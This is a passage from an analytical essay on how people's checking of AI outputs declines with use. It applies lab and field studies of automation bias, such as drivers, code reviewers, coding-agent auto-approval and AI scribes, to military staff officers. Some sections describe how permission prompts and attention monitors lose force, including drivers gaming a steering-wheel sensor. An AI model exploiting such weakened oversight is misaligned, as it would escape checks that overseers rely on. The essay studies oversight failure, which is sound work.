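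The case therefore combines findings that each support only part of it. Arithmetic makes it close to certain that most users of a reliable aid will see few errors or none for a long time. Good evidence shows that people give little weight to rare events they have seldom or never seen, and that hearing about a failure protects them less than experiencing one. The last step, extending results from an afternoon's experiment to half a year of use, is the weakest. The experiments with early warnings give some reason to doubt it, since a warning that people received as they began making decisions still had an effect after a run of safe outcomes.

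A direct test would compare trained and untrained officers who used the same model for six months, with a few errors planted each week and a log of what the officers checked. If experience overrides instruction, the trained officers should check more at first but eventually check about as little as the others. If both groups check less over time but the trained officers stay ahead, the course still helps, even though it hasn't prevented complacency.

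The test would also need a third group who took the course and then worked without the model for six months, because people forget much of what they learn in courses even if nothing contradicts it. If this group checked as little on their return as the trained officers who had used the model every day, forgetting would be the likelier cause, and repeating the course might be enough. If they still checked carefully, the cause would be the daily run of correct answers, and the same experience could weaken the effect of a repeated course.

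## Why a language model's written answers are hard to keep checking

Most of the experiments described so far used gauges, radar screens or simulated valves. Staff officers read text, which takes longer to check and gives fewer signs that it needs checking.

### A gauge and a page

A gauge shows one value, and the person watching it knows where the pointer should be. One glance is the whole check.

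A wrong claim in a written answer looks like a right one. A mistaken grid reference has as many digits as a correct one, and a mistaken unit designation often belongs to a real unit. To check a paragraph, the captain has to split it into separate claims, decide which ones matter, find the source of each, read enough of the source to understand the context, and compare the two. She also has to look for anything important that the paragraph leaves out, which means reading reports it doesn't mention. Most of the claims will turn out to be right, and she has no alarm to show her where to start checking.

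Small error rates also add up over a page. If a summary makes 30 claims and the model gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14,

or about one summary in seven.

### Six claims, checked one by one

Suppose the model condenses forty overnight patrol reports into this paragraph: "At 0340 a patrol saw a towed gun at grid 472 318. Three patrols saw trucks on the northern road. The river bridge can carry 30 tonnes. No patrol reported mines. The enemy is probably moving its supply route north." The times below are rough guesses for an officer who has all the reports on her computer.

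| Claim | What a check involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The gun was at 472 318 | Open one report and compare six digits | 20 seconds |
| The patrol saw it at 0340 | Look at the same report again | 5 seconds |
| Three patrols saw trucks on the northern road | Search the reports for the road and read each passage | 5 minutes |
| The bridge can carry 30 tonnes | Find the engineers' latest survey | 10 minutes |
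| No patrol reported mines | Read all forty reports | 30 minutes |
| The enemy is probably moving its supply route | Compare earlier days and consider other explanations | No clear end |

She can check both claims about the gun in under half a minute, but the next three take 45 minutes. Searching for the word "mine" would be quicker than reading everything, but it would miss a patrol report that described wires across a track instead. The model may also have copied the figure for the bridge correctly from a survey that a flood has since made obsolete, in which case comparing the summary with that survey would not reveal the error.

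The students with the simulated spacecraft tended to skip the more laborious steps, and the captain, with five minutes to spare, will probably do the same, checking the claim about the gun but not the one about mines. When she opens a report and finds that it matches, she may feel that she has checked the summary, although a convoy's safety may depend on the claim about mines.

### When the source is on the same screen

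When the source is next to the claim, readers don't have to search for it, but they still have to compare the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment of this kind with 2,784 people as an example of automation bias. According to the report, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The results of the original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), are more complicated.

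Online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one figure, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, modelling the errors on those of real language models. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others did, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. That reluctance still matters where a missed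 error does more harm than a needless correction, as it usually does with enemy positions.

Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures. This is a correlation, and only 1,230 of the workers had taken the survey. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no noticeable difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which seems to conflict with the first-failure effect. But more than half of the later suggestions were wrong, so workers who began with three correct ones soon had reason to be suspicious too.

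The type of error affected how often workers caught it far more than any of these conditions did. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the emissions reporting rules to spot. After the first three tables, they spent an average of 48 seconds on each later table. At that pace, checking a summary with 30 claims would take 24 minutes, even with every source already open at the right place.

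These workers had no stake in the emissions figures, which may have made them less careful than a staff officer would be. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Expertise did not protect the air traffic controllers or the physicians described earlier, but experiments with online workers probably overstate the problem for people who know the subject and care about the result.

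### Citations, links and tone

Citations help readers check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions.

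People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Mouse activity showed that participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10 per cent. Holding the mouse over a citation revealed its web address, so some of these checks may have gone no further. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but it is unclear whether checking caused the doubt or resulted from it. Participants had nothing at stake in the answers, so checking so few may have been sensible.

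Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults search results on nine topics, including vaccine schedules and inflation. Reference links raised trust in AI-generated answers, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. But people who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none.

The same experiment tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was in parts of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust, even when some of it signalled high confidence. Wickens and colleagues had recommended showing low confidence so that users would check, but people who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers. They may simply have discounted what they read. But links and highlighting were separate conditions, so these people probably had no source to open. An officer with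 the patrol reports at hand might respond differently.

The drop in trust when uncertainty was visible suggests indirectly that a confident tone discourages doubt. Neither experiment varied how well the answers were written, so the effect of fluency remains untested here. Readers plausibly treat polished prose as a sign of care, because a person who writes a clear, well-referenced paragraph has usually read the sources, whereas a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. A proper test would show people the same facts and errors in polished and clumsy prose, and record which sources they opened.

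Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, raise the same concern about AI-written literature reviews, where fluent text with citations can hide the fact that nobody has verified it. Their 63 participants, mostly students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes with a system that drafts such reviews and requires the user's approval at several points. When asked afterwards about trusting its summaries without further human checking, they gave an average rating of 3.02 out of 5, and 35 per cent gave a 4 or 5. Those who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. The study shows that many people can go through compulsory approval steps and still think further checking unnecessary. It recorded participants' opinions but not whether they checked the text, so it can't show how many approved text they had not verified.

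### Checks that never reach the error

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* recorded how people checked an AI agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the tests despite a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They readily noticed the visible failures but repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

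In a task involving a member's bill, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To catch the defect this way, a participant had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

People relied on the compulsory tests alone in only six of the 71 cases. In another 23, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. These two groups account for 29 of the 43 defects that people failed to repair. Of the other 14, people tested a plausible but unrelated risk in five cases, produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it in five, and recognised the defect but didn't fix it in four.

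The programmers usually did not realise that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but one group had only seven people and the other six. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

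The captain could make the same mistake by rereading the summary for anything that sounds wrong, or by asking the model whether it is accurate. She also can't run a summary to see whether it works, as the programmers could with code. But she knows her subject and can read the patrol reports without special training, whereas some of the participants did not fully understand the code they were approving.

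### Errors that nobody traces back

Halfway through the programming experiment, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing the results and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done one set of tasks by then.

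A staff rarely gets results like these. If the model overestimates the fuel needed for a move by 20 per cent, the trucks come back with fuel left over, and nobody asks why. If the estimate is 20 per cent too low, the column stops short, and people blame mud, a detour or drivers who left their engines running. Those causes may also have contributed, so even an honest inquiry might not trace the shortage to the model.

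Many outputs are never tested. If the commander rejects a course of action, nobody finds out whether its timings would have worked. If a summary says that the enemy will probably withdraw and the enemy stays, the forecast may still have been reasonable. If an officer rewrote half of a draft before it went out and nobody kept the original, nobody can later tell whether the officer or the model introduced a mistake. In all these cases the officer hears of no error by the model, just as when the model is right.

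Even when a visible error makes people check more carefully, a single correct task afterwards may undo most of that benefit. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive.

### Rarer errors and rare targets

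Staff cannot infer a model's error rate on patrol reports from its general test scores. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the leading systems as uneven, excelling at some hard tasks and failing at some simpler ones. Their report also describes models that did well on general tests but still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. In another study, models that developers had tuned to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, though their test scores were similar. Because models keep improving, staff would have to measure the error rate on their own documents and measure it again with each new version.

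When a better model makes fewer errors, each one takes longer to find. If one claim in 200 is wrong and a check takes 48 seconds, an officer spends an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes checking for each error she finds. If a new model cuts the rate to one in 2,000, that rises to nearly 27 hours, even if she never overlooks an error.

A reader may also overlook a larger share of a model's errors when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in displays somewhat like airport X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. People would still miss fewer rare targets in total, about 3 of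 10 over 1,000 displays, compared with about 35 of 500 common ones.

Part of this effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in which people answered in under three seconds on average. When targets fell from half of the displays to 2 per cent, misses rose from 10 to 31 per cent. Among people who could press a key to correct their previous answer, misses rose only from 4 to 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Many of the misses evidently came from people who had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Each group had only ten people, so a smaller effect of rarity may have remained even with corrections. An officer comparing a figure with its source works more slowly and can go back to a paragraph until she sends it.

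Laboratory studies also differ from officers' work in how much feedback people get. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The drop in willingness was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Officers seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. Small studies also reported larger drops, which may be a sign of publication bias.

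Other findings carry over to text more easily. An X-ray image stays in view until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a page. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which also affects readers. But an officer can't spot a wrong grid reference just by looking at it, as she could a gun in a suitcase. She has to compare it with its source. The search experiments also made people examine every display, so they are evidence about how many errors an officer catches when she checks, not about whether she checks at all. They give good reason to expect that she will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, but they don't show how much larger.

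A luggage-screening game suggests that people's chance of spotting a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. At these rates, players would miss an item found in one bag in 100 about 8 times in 10,000 bags, and an item ten times rarer about 7 times. The comparison is rough, because the items were different and players had little chance to learn what the rarest ones looked like.

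Officers have the same difficulty with a model's rare mistakes. A model may swap digits fairly often but reverse which unit is supporting which only once in several thousand claims. If readers respond to rare errors as the players did, they would miss nearly as many reversals from a new model that made them one-tenth as often.

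## What records of weeks and months of use show

In the spacecraft experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, but even that run took only two hours. If months of correct answers reduce checking, the decline should appear in records of people using an aid in ordinary life. Researchers have such records for drivers, programmers and doctors. Hardly any of them include known errors, so they are better evidence of how people's behaviour changed than of what people missed.

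### A month in a car that steers

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over, because these systems have trouble with many common road features. This is much like the laboratory monitoring tasks, but drivers do it for weeks, in traffic, with a phone within reach.

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded every trip that ten volunteers made in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a system of this kind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried out the research jointly. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling a phone or other electronics, or had both hands off the wheel.

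After a month, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). These are corrected figures. The article first said disengagement had more than doubled, but the researchers found mistakes in their video coding, rechecked all the Volvo footage and got a larger increase.

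Such ratios can make changes seem larger than they are. The study estimated odds, and tripling the odds of something that happens 10 per cent of the time raises its frequency to 25 per cent, not 30. The seventeenfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If drivers at first had both hands off the wheel 1 per cent of the time, it would bring them to about 15 per cent, but if they started at 0.1 per cent, they would still be below 2 per cent.

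The volunteers picked up their phones more only when they used Pilot Assist. If the cause were that they had got used to the cameras, phone use should have risen in every kind of driving. Late in the month, they were still no more disengaged with cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, than when they drove without any automation. Few of them used cruise control by itself, so the comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving is stronger evidence.

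In a follow-up, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared the first two weeks with the last two for 29 drivers in three groups. In two groups of ten, drivers using Pilot Assist were more often distracted or hands-free in the later period. The nine drivers in the third group were highly distracted throughout. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that these nine drivers spent more than 30 per cent of their time with the system on other activities, including eating, grooming and using electronics.

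Only the third group drove with both software updates the car received during the three-year study, one to the lane-centring and one to the attention reminders. For this group, the researchers had also started recruiting only people who did a lot of highway driving, where the system works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that seeing the system perform well so often may have made these drivers inattentive sooner, though they can't rule out the software updates as the cause.

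If exposure is the reason, the third group may have drifted like the others, but faster. Someone who drives sixty highway miles a day could see more faultless steering in a week than an occasional highway driver sees in a month, and a comparison of two-week periods would miss a decline that took three days. Plotting distraction against miles driven instead of weeks might reveal it. Or these drivers may have been willing to take their eyes off the road from the first trip.

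The change within the first two groups is some of the better evidence that complacency can build up over weeks. Each group drove with a single version of the software, so the drivers weren't responding to a system that had improved. Every version required hands on the wheel, which gives a rough standard for how much attention they should have paid. Some drivers may have learned which stretches of road the system could handle, where a glance away may have been fairly safe. The researchers measured distraction but not how many of the system's mistakes the drivers caught too late.

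### What drivers learned from attention reminders

The IIHS article also describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only by detecting whether they applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

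The drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles, of which only 72 escalated. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers also cleared the reminders about half a second faster after the first week.

In the seconds around each reminder, the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after clearing a reminder. Anyone who followed only the escalations would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

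The drivers had learned to do what the sensor measured. They had some reason to treat the reminders as a nuisance, because about half appeared when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. The fall in escalations is based on few events, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may reflect the behavior of a handful of people. But the same thing could easily happen with an office program in which officers tick a box to confirm that they have read the source. They could tick faster and leave fewer boxes overdue without reading any more than before.

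### Four hundred people reviewing AI-written code

Code review is closer to staff work than driving is, because the reviewer reads something an AI has written and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses data from public software projects on GitHub where five AI coding agents had proposed changes. It covers 11,429 reviews over 207 days in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes.

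Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews at the midpoint. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 per cent in the first half to 36.6 per cent in the second. About 52 per cent of reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28 per cent approved less often, and the rest did not change. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8 per cent in the last. A straight line fitted this rise better than a series of sudden steps, so these reviewers seem to have changed gradually.

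Yu and colleagues found no decline in how varied the vocabulary of reviewers' comments was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code, or how often they asked for something to be done. One might expect these to fall if reviewers were losing interest. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. Each reviewer's style changed somewhat, but in different directions. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so an organisation that waited for comments to become less technical would get no early warning.

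However, the steady wording of the comments is weak evidence of steady attention, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment leaves no text to analyse. A reviewer could stop reading half the changes and still write equally good comments on the rest.

Approval might also have risen because the agents' code got better. Reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything, since their approval of changes written by humans showed no trend in overlapping projects over the same months. When Yu and colleagues accounted for the calendar date, approval still rose with a reviewer's experience, and the date itself made almost no difference. This is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation, because an improved agent reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. But each reviewer gains experience as the calendar advances, so the two effects are hard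 to separate, and Yu and colleagues say they cannot rule out better code.

Reviewers could also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. The changes they received would then have deserved approval more often, even if the agents had not improved.

The rise in approval can't be called complacency without a measure of code quality. The missing evidence is the share of approved changes that later had to be repaired or removed. That share should have risen if reviewers became careless while the code stayed the same, and stayed level or fallen if the code improved and reviewers were as careful as before. If reviewers became careless and the code also improved, the two effects could have partly cancelled out. Someone would then also have to judge the quality of the proposed changes, including those that reviewers rejected.

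### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked permission before each action by default, but programmers could switch to automatic approval and interrupt it when they wanted to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions chose it in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

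Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve every step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This could be sensible, since many single steps are so easy to undo that checking them isn't worth the effort.

The rise in interruptions doesn't rule out complacency. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people intervened less often overall. A fair comparison of the two groups would count refusals and interruptions together. It would also account for the length of turns, because interrupting 9 per cent of ten-minute turns means fewer interruptions per hour than interrupting 5 per cent of one-minute turns.

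Many interruptions also aren't about catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less positive than the company, concluding that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

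Later figures suggest that the permission prompts were not a strong safeguard to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them, and that paid testers blocked about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Giving up such prompts may therefore reduce safety less than the rise in automatic approval suggests. The decline in blocking among the testers looks like complacency, but it happened within one session, and tiredness could have contributed.

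The February figures also compare users with different levels of experience, who may differ in other ways. The data cover users who had joined since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 100 new users, 75 are cautious and use automatic approval in 10 per cent of their sessions, and 25 are bold and use it in 50 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. If all the bold users but only eight of the cautious ones reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is about 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The real dropout rates may be very different. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each reviewer's later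 reviews with the same reviewer's earlier ones. The same comparison for Claude Code would show how much individual users changed.

Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from the default setting at the time, which pushed beginners towards approving each step until they changed it. It also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, as one would hope if the agent was getting better.

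Anthropic's interpretation is plausible for code, which a programmer can run and test before release. The company notes that the shift might be slower or take another form where checking an output requires as much expertise as producing it. An officer supervising a model's summaries would also have less information for deciding whether to step in.

### How much doctors edit AI-drafted notes

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the clinical note, which the doctor should read and correct before signing. The often-repeated figure that doctors change about 9 per cent of the words comes from Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered used a scribe to produce 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor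 could supply editing data for 960 individual notes. Doctors had changed 9.0 per cent of the words in the median note and left 14.9 per cent of the notes unchanged.

The figure is a snapshot, so it doesn't show whether editing declined. Editing also varied widely. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent. The median was 8.3 per cent in family practice and 34.4 per cent among ear, nose and throat specialists, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes. Some of this variation must come from how well a draft suits the specialty or the doctor's taste, which has little to do with vigilance.

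Taylor and colleagues also had doctors grade 356 drafts for errors, and 19 (5.3 per cent) contained one that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. If such errors were equally common in the notes that doctors left unedited, about 0.8 per cent of all notes, or some 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record with one. The true number is probably lower, because doctors had more reason to leave a good draft alone. But the grades and the editing figures were separate data, so we don't know how many of the serious errors the doctors fixed.

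The share of words a doctor changes in a note is a poor measure of how well the doctor checked it. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example in workshop slides that accompany Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. She and a patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". Correcting this error means changing one word. A doctor who rewrote a fifth of the note for style but missed the error would have a much higher share of words changed than one who corrected only that word.

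The most extensive data on editing over time come from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a study of 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network between May 2024 and November 2025. From the start, physicians accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the scribe's text unchanged, and this share stayed broadly stable for more than a year. The pattern was the same for primary care physicians and other specialists, and for men and women.

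Aslim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that physicians relied on the text more as they gained experience. In their statistical model, the acceptance rate was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in the first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. For primary care physicians, the increase after six to twelve months was 30.5 points. But these physicians accepted 80 to 85 per cent of the text from the start, so that increase would take them well above 100 per cent. The model probably counts months when a physician didn't use the scribe as months of zero acceptance. If so, the increases reflect both more physicians using the scribe and physicians editing its text less, and the raw figures are a better guide to the change in editing.

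Those raw figures show no sign that editing declined over a year, which is evidence against a large and steady drift. But they don't show that physicians kept checking as carefully. The acceptance rate covers only the notes that physicians kept, not the drafts they discarded. It also doesn't distinguish a physician who read every line and found nothing to change from one who signed at once. The scribe lets physicians highlight part of a note and see the matching passage of the conversation. A monthly record of how often they used this feature would come much closer to measuring the checking rate.

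*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports a controlled trial without random assignment. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among clinicians who used an AI writing aid and from 1.27 to 1.23 among those who didn't. The paper presents the fall among users as a sign that the aid had not added to the work of review, but it could also have happened because reviewers had started to trust the aid too much. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the aid may have had no effect on revisions.

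### Confidence in checking over six months

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German academic institute three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 per cent of respondents, and their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. The share who felt able to check a solution to a difficult problem rose from 86 to 91 per cent, then fell to 68 per cent. For simple problems, the share fell from 100 to 86 per cent.

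These answers show how able people felt, not how often they checked. Someone who feels less able to check may stop checking or become more careful. The lower confidence may also have been realistic. In the last survey, nearly everyone who had used ChatGPT on the hardest of four test problems believed its solution was right, but fewer than half of all respondents solved that problem correctly.

The groups were small, with 21, 36 and 23 members. Some people left and others joined between surveys, and the proportion of students grew from 43 to 61 per cent. The fall from 91 to 68 per cent could be partly because different people answered. If the fall is real, it suggests that people use AI most for work they feel less and less able to judge, which is a different problem from complacency.

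### Complacency and its rivals

Experiments and field records differ mainly in when checking declines. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people did badly almost at once and got no worse. The third group of drivers and the hospital physicians also reached a steady level early, although nobody knows whether the physicians' level was too low. The other drivers and the code reviewers changed over weeks or months. People may adjust to an aid after a certain amount of good experience, which a heavy user gets in days and a light user in months. Or the slow changes may have other causes, which laboratories exclude by keeping the aid, tasks and people the same.

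A fall in the average rate of checking could have four main explanations other than complacency. The aid may have improved, or users may have learned which outputs need a check. Users may also have started giving the aid easier tasks. Or the cautious users may have stopped using it, which would lower the average even if no individual checked less.

Showing the same people comparable planted errors in their first and sixth months would help to tell these explanations apart. Neither a better aid nor easier tasks would stop a careful user from finding a planted error. Skilled users should find as many as before with fewer checks, while complacent users should find fewer. Following the same people would also keep dropouts from explaining any change among those who stayed. None of the studies in the table did all of this.

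| Study | Duration | Measure | Direction of change | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues, 10 drivers | 4 weeks | Handling electronics, or both hands off the wheel | More disengagement | Learned skill: drivers knew where the system worked well |
| Reagan and colleagues, 29 drivers | 4 weeks | Distraction or hands-free driving | Up in two groups, high throughout in the third | Learned skill; software and recruitment for the third group |
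| IIHS, 14 Tesla drivers | 1 month | Reminders, escalations, and distraction around reminders | Reminders and distraction up, escalations down | Learned skill at clearing reminders; a few drivers may dominate |
| Yu and colleagues, 400 code reviewers | 207 days | Share of reviews that approved the change | Up from 30.5% to 36.6% | Better models, or easier tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Up to 5 months | Full automatic approval; interruptions | Both up | Users dropping out; better models |
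| Taylor and colleagues, 31 doctors | 2 months | Share of words changed | Median 9.0%, no trend measured | None needed, as there is no trend to explain |
| Aslim and colleagues, 1,868 physicians | Up to 18 months | Share of AI text accepted unchanged | Stable at 80–90% | Changes in drafts or users could hide a trend |
| Hümmer and colleagues, 21 to 36 people per survey | About 6 months | Confidence in checking difficult problems | 86%, then 91%, then 68% | Users dropping out and joining |

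## What this means for military staffs

None of those records comes from a military staff, but staffs are quickly gaining the same kind of experience. Much of it comes through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its personnel approved versions of commercial language models.

### How many people use GenAI.mil, and for what

Officials' figures for the use of GenAI.mil don't agree. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that one and a half million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Two weeks later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced that over 1.6 million had used the platform since it opened. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put that total at 1.7 million and said that only about half a million seemed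 to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). Michael was therefore probably counting everyone who had ever tried the platform. Graham (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026) reports a still higher number from the same week as Mazol's, so either the two officials counted different things or one of them was wrong.

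The half million matter most for complacency. CDAO also reported tens of millions of prompts in the first six months. Even 90 million would average only 56 for each of the 1.6 million users, or about two a week, and at that rate a user will take a long time to build up a run of correct answers. Someone who asks ten questions every working day gets over 600 answers in three months.

In late August the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. According to its release, the tool supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested more specific uses, such as reconciling supply and maintenance updates or drafting transportation requirements. Officials from the department and OpenAI also said they did not want people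 to use the platform's models for combat.

GenAI.mil accepts only unclassified material, and the invented captain's patrol reports would normally be classified. So for now, the platform's figures are better evidence about supply officers and headquarters staff than about her. That may change, because Mazol said the department would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks.

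Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Staff presumably spent some of the 200 hours reading the source papers, and might have noticed a wrong claim while doing so. An officer who spent all five hours checking the draft, at five minutes a claim, could check sixty claims.

### Verify everything, and use it every day

*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that the platform reminds users to double-check everything it provides. It also quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's message telling every member of the department to start using the tool immediately and to treat it as a teammate. An officer can follow both instructions, but her supervisor can easily see only whether she uses the tool, not whether she checks its output.

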